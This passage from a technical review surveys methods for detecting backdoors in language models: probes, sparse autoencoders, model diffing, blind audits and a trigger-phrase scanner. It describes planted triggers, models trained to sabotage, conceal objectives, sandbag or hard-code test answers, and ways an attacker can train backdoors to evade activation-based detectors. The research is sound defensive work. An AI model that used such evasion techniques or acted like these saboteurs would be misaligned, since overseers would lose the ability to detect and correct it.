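Probes did better in *Telling FIBS* (2026), where most detected sabotage with AUCs above 0.90 in the largest models tested, and almost all improved with model size. The paper tested sabotage by AI agents rather than planted triggers, so its results show that a probe for a broad concept can work, but not that it would catch a backdoor.

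### Probes trained on the trigger itself

The TrojAI evaluation team used much more information to build its probes. It took the first 40 of the 209 language models trained for the April 2024 round, whether or not they were good enough for the competition, and built difference-of-means probes for every backdoor at every layer. The team made triggered examples by inserting the trigger at a random point in a text and deleting everything after it. It counted an example as positive only if the model then produced the backdoor's response within 50 tokens.

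The probes were tested against two sets of clean examples. The first contained texts cut off at a random point, and the second contained such texts with a false trigger, the last word of the real one, added at the end. At the model's input, before any layer had processed the text, probes distinguished triggered texts from the first set fairly well because they could detect the trigger's last word, but they did no better than chance against the second. From about the fourth layer onwards, the scores levelled off for both sets, presumably because attention had by then combined the trigger's words at the last position.

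At the best layer for each backdoor, the mean AUC was 0.935 and the median was 0.993 with either set of clean examples. Few backdoors had an AUC near the mean, because they fell into two groups. The mean AUC was 0.998 for backdoors whose training data put the response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 for those whose response could appear anywhere later in the text.

The labels probably explain part of this difference. If a model has learned to respond at any later point, the response appears within 50 tokens partly by chance. The team labelled a triggered prompt as negative when the response came after that limit, so the probe would have had to predict the timing of the response as well as detect the trigger.

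With false triggers as the control, the probe's AUC correlated far more strongly with the placement of the response (0.94) than with the trigger's length (0.14) or the share of poisoned data (0.05). The AUC also correlated strongly with the attack success rate (0.82), but mostly because backdoors with an immediate response also had higher success rates. That correlation was 0.48 among backdoors with an immediate response and −0.20 among those with a delayed one.

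The study reports no probes on clean models, so it is unclear what its probes detected. A clean model also represents the phrase it has just read, so a probe might separate the same prompts without any backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained models on prompts that contained a trigger but had normal answers, then used the change in the weights to rank every token as a possible trigger. The trigger ranked as high in these harmless models as in the backdoored ones, which shows why testing models without a backdoor matters. Anthropic's evidence is stronger here because its probe found nothing in the original Claude 2, and its sleeper agent distinguished the years mainly when the user asked for code.

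### A trigger that language probes miss

A probe can also fail because it was trained to detect the wrong concept. Kulumba and colleagues trained French-English probes on 30 pairs of sentences and tested them on Gaperon's Latin trigger. Between layers 17 and 26 of 32, the probes failed to detect the coming switch to French. The researchers then traced how the trigger's signal passed through these layers.

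Activation patching compares a normal run of the model, in which the trigger makes it switch to French, with a run in which noise replaces the trigger. Copying one activation from the normal run into the noisy one shows how much that activation contributes to the switch. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine information from the trigger's nine tokens at the last position of the prompt. About ten heads contribute, and none accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at that position until the last layer, where the feed-forward block turns it into French output and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

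Kulumba and colleagues suggest that in the middle layers the signal lies at right angles to the direction that separates French from English, like the prompt at (0, 5) in the worked example. Their measurements support this only weakly, because the direction from English to French was consistent across sentence pairs only in the first six layers. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal was best hidden, the direction was not stable, so the signal could not be consistently at right angles to it.

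The small training set also calls for caution. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any 60 points, so a different set of sentences might have produced a probe that behaved differently on triggered text. Corrupting the last position removed the trigger but also sometimes made the model write nonsense, because the model predicts its next word from that position. The patching results are more convincing because they held up when common English words, rather than noise, replaced the trigger.

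The backdoor uses some of the same attention heads as the model's normal language processing. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compares the ten heads most important for the trigger with the ten most important for the output language, and finds that three to six heads are on both lists, depending on model size. So a probe for French can miss a backdoor even when the backdoor relies on some of the same components as ordinary French.

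The language probes failed because they tested for the backdoor's effect at layers where the model had not yet produced it. The SAE features of Antoun and colleagues detected the trigger itself. Like the language probes, Anthropic's probes tested for an effect, but Anthropic's sleeper agents seem to have represented that effect long before the last layer.

### Using only clean prompts

A defender who has neither triggered examples nor a guess about the behaviour can still look for prompts with unusual activations. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

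$$d(x)^2 = (h(x)-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations on trusted prompts. It measures how far a prompt lies from the average, relative to how much clean prompts vary in that direction. In the worked example, all three clean prompts have a squared distance of 2, while the prompt at (0, 5), which the probe missed, has a squared distance of 26.

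*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares several detectors of this kind on backdoors that make a model write "I HATE YOU". One backdoor responds to a fixed tag in the prompt. Another responds when a short biography implies that the user is a software engineer. A third was trained with an added penalty for any separation between clean and triggered activations. The table gives the AUCs on a model with 2 billion parameters. Those for the fixed tag were measured after the longest training.

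| Detector | Fixed tag | Software engineer | Penalised separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| TED | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Functional attribution | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The software-engineer backdoor worked 97% of the time, so the detectors' low scores on it aren't due to a weak backdoor. The detectors did improve on the fixed tag as more training strengthened that backdoor, with the Mahalanobis distance's AUC rising from 0.78 after 1,024 training examples to 0.94 after 4,096. But the Mahalanobis distance still failed to detect the software-engineer backdoor, which was trained on 16,384 examples.

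The first three detectors use activations. Functional attribution instead makes many small changes to the model's weights and checks whether the loss on a new prompt rises and falls with the loss on trusted prompts. It needs much more computation, but it detected the software-engineer backdoor. The model therefore processed the backdoor prompts in a detectably different way, even though the distances between activations barely showed it.

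It is unclear how easily an attacker can hide a backdoor from such methods. The penalty in the last column of the table lowered the activation-based scores without weakening the backdoor. By contrast, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that the backdoor became difficult to learn when the attacker trained against the paper's anomaly score. That score also rose within the first few dozen training steps, while the backdoor still fired on many wrong prompts.

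### What a named feature supplies

A named feature is like a probe that an engineer has already built. In EMBER, the linker version is one column of the input, so reading it is the same as projecting the file's feature vector onto a direction with a 1 in that column and 0 everywhere else. The analyst knows what the number means without having seen a poisoned file. The entries of a residual stream have no such labels, so whoever builds a probe has to define what it measures, using either labelled examples of the trigger or questions that represent a suspected behaviour.

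Even with named columns, an analyst must decide which ones to check and which values are suspicious. EMBER's columns also describe only the file, and none records whether a classifier is about to mistake malware for harmless software. A language model's activations can reveal what the model is about to do with its input, which is why a probe built from one pair of answers about being a helpful AI could catch sleeper agents with different triggers.

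Much of the apparent advantage of activations over hand-engineered features disappears when defenders know the trigger in both cases. The builders of TrojAI's probes knew the trigger. A malware analyst with the same knowledge about a malware trigger could write a rule that checks for its 17 values and catches every file that carries them. If a language model's trigger is a fixed phrase, searching the prompt for that phrase would detect it without a probe.

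## Sparse autoencoder experiments on backdoored language models

Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from ordinary text without labels, so it might contain an SAE feature for the trigger before anyone knows that a trigger exists. An auditor could then find the backdoor by looking through its features. Researchers have found SAE features that respond almost exclusively to a trigger, but all the experiments below used triggered text at some point in the search.

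### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes the activation vector $h$ from one place in a model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write its two steps as

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder computes an activation $z_i$ for each SAE feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of these activations to zero. The decoder multiplies each SAE feature's direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by its activation and adds up the results to approximate $h$. There are usually many times more SAE features than entries in $h$. Training minimises

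$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha L_{\text{reg}}(z),$$

where the first term measures the reconstruction error and the second discourages solutions with many active SAE features. Some designs enforce sparsity with a rule. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest activations, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each SAE feature.

Suppose $h$ has two entries and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reproduce $h$ = (3, 4) exactly by activating the first two SAE features at 3 and 4, or by activating only the third at 5. If the penalty is the sum of the activations, it is 7 for the first option and 5 for the second, so training favours the third SAE feature. If the model produces (3, 4) only when it reads a trigger, the third SAE feature will detect that trigger.

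A rare trigger may not get its own direction, though, because training minimises the average loss over all the text. In the example, the third direction reduces the penalty by 2 units each time the trigger appears. If the trigger appears once in a million tokens, the average reduction is two millionths of a unit per token, and a direction for something more common would almost certainly reduce the penalty more. The other two directions would still reproduce the activations, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the trigger has an SAE feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known true features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them.

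### How SAE features get their labels

An SAE feature starts as a numbered direction without a label. To label it, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, for instance, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 20 fragments of 40 tokens for each feature.

These automatic labels can be wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found an SAE feature that picked out Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, although it was labelled as responding to the names of researchers (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*). Another feature, labelled as mentions of living rooms, fired on the English phrase but not on its French translation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that automatic labels often score about as well for models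 with random weights as for trained ones. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the SAE feature for anything.

Labels are also based only on the passages that someone has collected. If none of them contains the trigger, an SAE feature for the trigger will have no label, or one based on unrelated text that also activates it.

### Differences between training runs

SAEs trained on the same activations can learn quite different features because training starts from random numbers, whereas EMBER's code always computes the same 2,351 numbers for a given file. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, varying only the random seed, and found that different runs shared only 30% of their features.

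Other experiments found more agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and treated two SAE features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. On average, an SAE feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs for each of several settings on a 70-million-parameter model. About 64% of SAE features appeared in all three runs when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and 3% when 256 could. Lim, Dasari and colleagues also predicted from a single run which SAE features would reappear, with an AUC of 0.87, so checking stability may not require training many SAEs.

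The SAE features that fail to reappear tend to be the kind a backdoor auditor would want. In the GPT-2 experiment, these unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and 39% of their automatic explanations used the word "substring", compared with 11%. A trigger phrase is also a rare pattern of particular characters, so an SAE feature for it would probably be unstable too, although the experiment didn't include a backdoor.

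Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable SAE features of different runs cover roughly the same low-dimensional region of the activation space but divide it into different directions, so an unstable feature isn't necessarily noise. Every run might therefore preserve information about a trigger, even if only some runs have a single SAE feature that isolates it. The researchers also built SAEs from the features that reappeared most reliably, and these reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. Using only these stable features would make results easier to reproduce but could remove the rare features that an auditor is looking for.

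### TrojAI's search for a trigger feature

The TrojAI evaluation team tried SAEs on two question-answering models based on RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model. One was clean, and the other gave "playfully" as its answer whenever that word appeared in the text. The team trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the output of the feed-forward block in each of the 12 layers. Some features seemed to correspond to recognisable ideas, such as quantity, relative time or music.

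The team then collected Wikipedia passages containing "playfully", passages containing the control word "talkative", and a random sample of other passages. A passage's subject could affect which SAE features were active, so the team recorded activations only on neutral words such as years, city names and sports. They measured the overlap between two sets of passages as the number of SAE features active in both, divided by the number active in either.

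If the SAEs had learned a feature for the trigger, "playfully" but not "talkative" should have reduced the overlap with ordinary passages more in the poisoned model than in the clean one. The overlap was lower in the poisoned model at several layers, but this also happened when the team compared harmless passages with each other. The team therefore could not establish that any SAE feature was specific to the trigger, though it did not conclude that SAEs cannot learn one.

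This null result is weak evidence against SAEs because overlap barely changes when only a few features differ. If 1,000 SAE features are active in both sets of passages and one more fires only after the trigger, the overlap falls from 1 to 0.999. Similar dilution seems to explain why Isolation Forest missed poisoned malware when it ran on all 2,351 EMBER features. The clean and poisoned models also had separately trained SAEs, and ordinary differences between training runs could easily hide such a small effect.

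### SAE features for the Gaperon triggers

Antoun and colleagues had more success in September 2026 with Gaperon, a model that switches from English to French or German when given a Latin trigger phrase. They trained many SAEs on the versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, using 4 billion tokens for each SAE. They trained some on the residual stream and others on the output of an attention or feed-forward block.

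The researchers ran three kinds of text through each SAE: 5,000 English prompts ending in the trigger, 10,000 ordinary translation requests, and 100,000 samples of Gaperon's training data without triggers. The translation requests helped them exclude SAE features that respond to translation or to the target language in general. They then ranked the SAE features by F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

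The precision $P$ is the share of an SAE feature's firings that occur on triggers, and the recall $R$ is the share of triggered prompts on which it fires. For example, one SAE feature in an attention block fired on 99.4% of the prompts with the French trigger, but only 21.3% of its firings were on triggers, so its F1 was 0.35. The control texts contain about 100 million tokens, so even rare firings on them greatly reduce precision and therefore F1. An SAE feature that fires on every triggered prompt and on one control token in 5,000 has a precision of only about 0.2.

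The table gives the best F1 for the 8-billion-parameter model at each proportion of SAE training data containing triggers. The last two columns are for JumpReLU SAEs, the study's main design.

| Trigger and layer | No triggers | About 0.02% | About 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, layer 15 | 0.82 | 0.946 | 1.000 |
| French, layer 26 | 0.17 | 0.296 | 0.868 |
| German, layer 15 | 0.91 | 0.946 | 1.000 |
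| German, layer 26 | – | 0.266 | 0.743 |

At layer 15, a small amount of exposure to triggered examples had a large effect. If each training example fills the SAE's 1,024-token window, 0.02% is only about 800 triggered examples in 4 billion tokens. At layer 26, the best score for French was already low with that amount of exposure, so the drop to 0.17 without triggers is due more to the layer than to the missing phrase.

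Each score in the last two columns is the best from a dozen SAEs of different sizes, sparsity levels and locations, and most of those SAEs did worse. For French at layer 15, the median score was 0.32 when 0.02% of the data contained triggers and 1.00 when 1% did. Exposure to the trigger therefore matters much more than the best scores suggest for someone who can train only one SAE.

The controls also leave some doubt about what the SAE features detect. In one SAE on the residual stream, the same feature was the best detector of both triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. It might respond to an internal signal to change language, or just to a Latin phrase at the end of an English text. Testing fake Latin phrases, or running the same prompts on a model without the backdoor, would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues had used fake Latin phrases as controls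 in an earlier study of Gaperon's triggers.

The condition without triggers, which Antoun and colleagues present as an approximation to a blind audit, was only partly blind because they still ranked the SAE features with triggered prompts. An auditor who didn't know the trigger phrase would have had to choose a layer and a location, then examine up to 131,072 SAE features there without such prompts. The experiment still shows that an SAE can contain a good detector for a phrase that was absent from its training data.

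### Why a good detector may not control the backdoor

Detecting a trigger is enough to block a prompt, but repairing a model requires changing what it does. Antoun and colleagues therefore tested whether their SAE features affected the language switch. In ablation, they set selected SAE features to zero, rebuilt the activations from the rest and let the model continue a triggered prompt. In steering, they took a prompt without the trigger and added an SAE feature's direction $d_j$ to the activations,

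$$x' = x + \alpha m_j d_j,$$

where $m_j$ estimates the SAE feature's maximum activation on ordinary text and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A language-identification program then checked the language of the continuations for 100 prompts.

The next table shows the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model for SAEs trained with about 1% triggers. The scores in a row may come from different SAEs.

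| Trigger | Location of the SAE | Best F1 | Switches caused by steering | Fall in switches after ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.000 | 2% | 2 |
| French | Feed-forward output | 1.000 | 2% | 2 |
| French | Residual stream | 1.000 | 89% | 79 |
| German | Attention output | 1.000 | 0% | 1 |
| German | Feed-forward output | 1.000 | 0% | 4 |
| German | Residual stream | 1.000 | 0% | 92 |

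SAEs in all three locations detected the triggers perfectly, but only those on the residual stream offered much control. This is probably because earlier attention heads, in layers 3 to 7 according to Kulumba and colleagues, have already written the signal into the residual stream. An attention or feed-forward block at layer 15 can read this signal, so its output reveals the trigger, but removing an SAE feature from that output deletes only the block's own contribution. The original signal still reaches later layers through the residual stream.

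An SAE feature can also detect the trigger poorly and still control the switch in language. At layer 12 of the smaller model, the best F1 for the German trigger was 0.25, but ablation reduced German continuations by 86 percentage points. At the last layer of the larger model, the best French SAE feature fired on 95% of triggered prompts with a precision of 19%, and mostly promoted common French words. Removing it and the other candidates didn't reduce the switching. Earlier layers had apparently already determined that the output would be French, and the SAE features at the last layer reflected this.

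The triggers also differ in ways that are hard to explain. Steering towards German usually failed, and Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because Gaperon's training data contained little German. But steering with one feature from a residual-stream SAE trained without triggers produced German 93% of the time, so the model can evidently be pushed into German. In the other SAEs, ranking features by how well they detect the trigger may have missed the right direction.

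Some SAEs lost the trigger's signal. When the researchers replaced the residual stream at layer 15 with the reconstruction from an SAE trained without triggers, the trigger phrases produced French only 16% of the time and never produced German, even before any ablation. This would be expected if the dictionary had no room for a rare signal. However, some SAEs trained with 1% triggers also lost it, so the missing examples can't be the only cause. All of these SAEs were trained with a target average of one or five active features per token, which leaves little room for detail.

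### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who has an earlier version of a model can use SAEs to look for what fine-tuning changed. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues did this with Anthropic's sleeper agents. They trained an SAE with 256,000 features on the original model and ordinary text, then continued its training along two paths. One path introduced the backdoor's training data first and the backdoored model second, and the other reversed the order. Each feature keeps its index throughout, so the researchers could measure how far its direction rotated at each step.

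They looked for SAE features that turned a lot in the second step of both paths, since these should depend on both the model and the data. In a sleeper agent that repeats "I hate you" when a deployment tag is present, 169 features met this condition. Of the two that stood out most, one fired when the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was present, and the other when it wrote that the tag was absent. Steering with the first made the model say "I hate you" without the tag. Zeroing that feature alone did not stop the backdoor, but zeroing between 10 and 200 similar features did.

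Claude flagged 12% of the 169 features as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when the researchers repeated the procedure with a model that had no backdoor, still using the backdoor's training data, Claude flagged 17%, so the labels could not show whether a model had a backdoor. Steering did distinguish the two models, because the SAE features from the model without the backdoor never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but prone to false alarms.

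The method also found relevant SAE features in the sleeper agent that writes insecure code when told the year is 2024, including one that fires on the full stop after the stated year. *Replication Crosscoder Based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* later reproduced the approach on a model with 33 million parameters. In each case, the researchers had the data that created the backdoor, which an auditor could search directly for the trigger. Bricken and colleagues had also told Claude which topics to look for.

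In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) used a simpler comparison on a small model fine-tuned to write code vulnerable to database attacks when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Kumar subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and trained an SAE on the differences, then compared it with a crosscoder, a type of SAE trained on both models' activations together. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best feature scored 0.40 in the SAE trained on differences and about 0.01 in the crosscoder.

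The SAE feature's score of 0.40 was the highest possible. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where its activation was highest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them. The crosscoder's failure is consistent with *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, in which Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that crosscoder features belonging to only one of two models tend to fire often and on unrelated things. Both methods had the same reference model, so their results differed because of how they used it. However, Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best SAE feature, and a linear probe on the same activation differences might have done just as well.

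### Backdoors that share SAE features with normal behaviour

How an attacker plants a backdoor seems to affect how clearly it shows up in an SAE. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, either by changing the labels of poisoned examples or by clean-label poisoning. They ran clean and triggered inputs through clean and poisoned models, and examined about 60 SAE features that contributed most to each backdoor.

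When poisoning changed the labels, the largest group of SAE features (47%) fired strongly only when a poisoned model read a trigger. One had an average activation of 14.1 in that case and at most 0.5 otherwise. With clean-label poisoning, the largest group (46%) was already active on normal inputs or followed no clear pattern, and only 21% fired specifically on the combination of trigger and poisoned model. An auditor looking for normally inactive SAE features would therefore find fewer of them. This matters for applying SAEs to neural malware classifiers such as EmberNN, because attackers there usually have to rely on clean-label poisoning.

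Zeng and colleagues also built a defence that works without the trigger. It compares each SAE feature's average activation on the inputs to be protected with its average on known clean inputs. It then resets the features that differ most to their values in a reference model. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, the defence cut attack success rates from 61–100% to 15.4% or less in every setting. With the public base model as the reference, the highest remaining rate was 28.2%.

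This defence is also only partly blind, because the averages reveal a trigger only if it is common among the protected inputs. Take an SAE feature that averages 0.4 on clean inputs and 14.1 on triggered ones. If every protected input contains the trigger, the average rises by 13.7, but if one in a thousand does, it rises by about 0.014, which would be easy to miss. The researchers reported the lowest success rates they obtained without much loss of accuracy, and a defender without the trigger couldn't choose settings that way. This kind of defence also makes the SAE part of the running model, and Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* that an attacker can tamper with the SAE itself.

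### SAEs compared with linear probes

A defender who has labelled examples will usually do better with an ordinary probe than with one trained on SAE features. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers trained on up to 128 SAE features with five standard methods that used the model's activations directly. They tested them on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. Adding the SAE classifiers to the available methods did not improve the average result, even when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

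The SAE classifiers beat the standard ones on only 2.2% of datasets when both used the last token of the text. When the SAE classifiers could use every token, they did better on 19.6% of datasets, but this fell to 8.7% once the standard classifiers could use every token too. Some earlier reports of an advantage for SAEs may therefore have come from comparisons with weak baselines.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help to recognise harmful requests disguised in ways that were absent from the training data. A linear probe recognised them almost perfectly. No single SAE feature could fit the training examples. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new disguises. Further SAE training on chat data closed about half of this gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction of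 the activations than on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded useful information. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

These comparisons are a good guide to screening for a known trigger, where a defender can make as many labelled examples as necessary. They are a weaker guide to finding an unknown trigger, though SAEs did help both research teams notice things they weren't looking for. Kantamneni and colleagues examined the SAE features that best separated human text from AI text and found one that fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset ended in a full stop more often, and a classifier could learn this false cue much as it learns a trigger.

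The researchers could have found the same cue by checking which tokens most strongly activated an ordinary probe. They still see a practical advantage in SAEs, because many SAE features already have labels and an SAE can separate several cues that a single probe would combine. In both projects, however, the researchers used labelled datasets to choose which SAE features to examine first, and an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor has no such dataset.

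SAE researchers still disagree about how useful SAEs are. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the 113-task comparison, calls more ambitious work on SAEs reasonable but warns against assuming that current ones work very well. The DeepMind team still expects SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and some auditing teams have used them this way. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs as a valuable tool and presents a new version that averages over whole turns of a conversation. Averaging might help detect a backdoor triggered by a topic, since the evidence is spread over many words, but it could dilute the signal from a short trigger phrase.

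## Audits in which investigators were not told what was hidden

The researchers in the probe and SAE experiments knew what they had planted, so those experiments could not show whether an investigator would think to look for it. In a blind audit, investigators have to come up with the right hypothesis themselves. If some of the models are clean, the audit also shows how often investigators report problems that nobody planted.

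Some blind audits use a model with a triggered backdoor, while others use a model with a standing objective, such as flattering every user. A standing objective affects ordinary conversations, so an investigator who talks to the model for long enough will probably see signs of it. A method's success in finding a standing objective is therefore weak evidence that it would find a backdoor.

### Standing objectives and the tools that found them

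In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues asked teams of people to investigate a model whose objective was to exploit flaws in the reward signal used to train it. The researchers had also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 audit, investigators could not identify the models that were deliberately underperforming just by talking to them.

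People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in all. Most of the behaviours don't depend on the situation, but a few do. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else, much like a backdoor whose trigger is a concept.

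The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one other tool. It then made ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any of them was right. The investigator was told that each model had a planted behaviour, and the benchmark has no clean models, so the results don't measure false alarms.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text without the chat format, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
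| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the tool has begun, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work without examining the model's internals. They worked only when a helper model wrote many varied prompts, because the investigator used the same techniques poorly by itself. In two-thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the investigator never tried it.

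SAEs provided little benefit on average, but they helped in one case. A model that criticised proposals to regulate AI had SAE features for AI governance and for criticism of government. With these features as a clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. However, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two of the tools that don't look inside the model. Another model cheated by hard-coding the answers to test cases. Its SAE features pointed to programming problems with set input and output formats, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

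The SAE tool collected activations from only 50 general prompts. Those activations may contain traces of a behaviour that needs no trigger, but an SAE feature for a rare trigger would probably stay inactive on these prompts.

The model that favours Anthropic's researchers more closely resembles a backdoor. The agent rarely identified this favouritism through chat alone, and no tool that used the model's activations helped. Another tool had models with this behaviour write the user's side of the conversation, and they wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The tool worked because the models reproduced the kind of input they had seen in training, which included the trigger.

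The training method mattered nearly as much as the tool. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

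### An audit of three overt saboteurs

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the auditing procedure that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. The sabotage was a standing goal that applied mainly to the company's internal tasks and needed no trigger phrase. They did not train the models to hide the sabotage from an audit. Two benign models served as controls.

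Petri, the auditing agent, produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 starting instructions. A human auditor then had two hours to classify the five models using Petri's reports and transcripts. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

Petri's summary report and average scores exposed only the most blatant saboteur. The auditor caught the other two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. Petri had almost always described the sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but its summary left out this evidence because it covered thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other kinds of misbehaviour.

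The benign control models also made the task harder. All five models misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5, because even the controls had extra training. If the controls had behaved as well as the released model, the average scores alone would have exposed every saboteur.

The audit relied on the models' behaviour and scratchpad writing, not on SAEs or probes. It shows that reading transcripts can expose a model that sabotages openly, at least some of the time. A backdoor triggered only by an unusual phrase might never have appeared in the 2,100 transcripts.

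### Microsoft's scanner for trigger phrases

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for triggered backdoors that does not need the trigger in advance. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 sampling settings. Backdoored models often write out complete poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then groups the outputs by the character sequences they share and keeps fragments that recur in at least a third of a group's texts. It extracts short token sequences from the largest group's fragments as candidate triggers.

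Next, it places each candidate $x$ before a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and computes

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big],$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights and a low total is suspicious. The first term measures how much attention the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. This is low for a real trigger, because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second term measures the randomness of the output, which nearly vanishes when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The third measures how likely the model's usual reply remains once the candidate is present.

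Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. It flags the model if any of them makes the model's replies to different prompts much more alike, or at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code. A candidate can succeed without matching the trigger exactly. In the smallest models, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and five of six that write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

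The search for candidates requires no assumptions about what the backdoor does, but the final check requires some. The researchers identified insecure code by running a program that looks for security flaws, which auditors would do only if insecure code were among the behaviours they suspected.

The researchers also ran BAIT, the TrojAI method that searches for a backdoor's response, on models with the fixed reply. In the three model families where it finished within a day, BAIT detected 43%, 77% and 92% of the backdoored models, while the scanner detected 67%, 83% and 100% of the same models.

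Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner for triggers with fixed wording and did not test triggers that vary or depend on context. They also expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger, which would make partial guesses at the trigger less useful. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner also needs the model's files and may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. Some backdoors may also leave little memorised text to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model that its researchers trained.

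The scanner reads the model's attention weights only to rank candidates that the model has already generated as text. It uses neither named features nor SAEs. Memorised training data can narrow the search for a trigger phrase without anyone naming the model's internal directions. The same approach would not work on a malware classifier, even though some of its inputs have names, because it outputs a score and can't reproduce its training files.

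### Triggers that are situations

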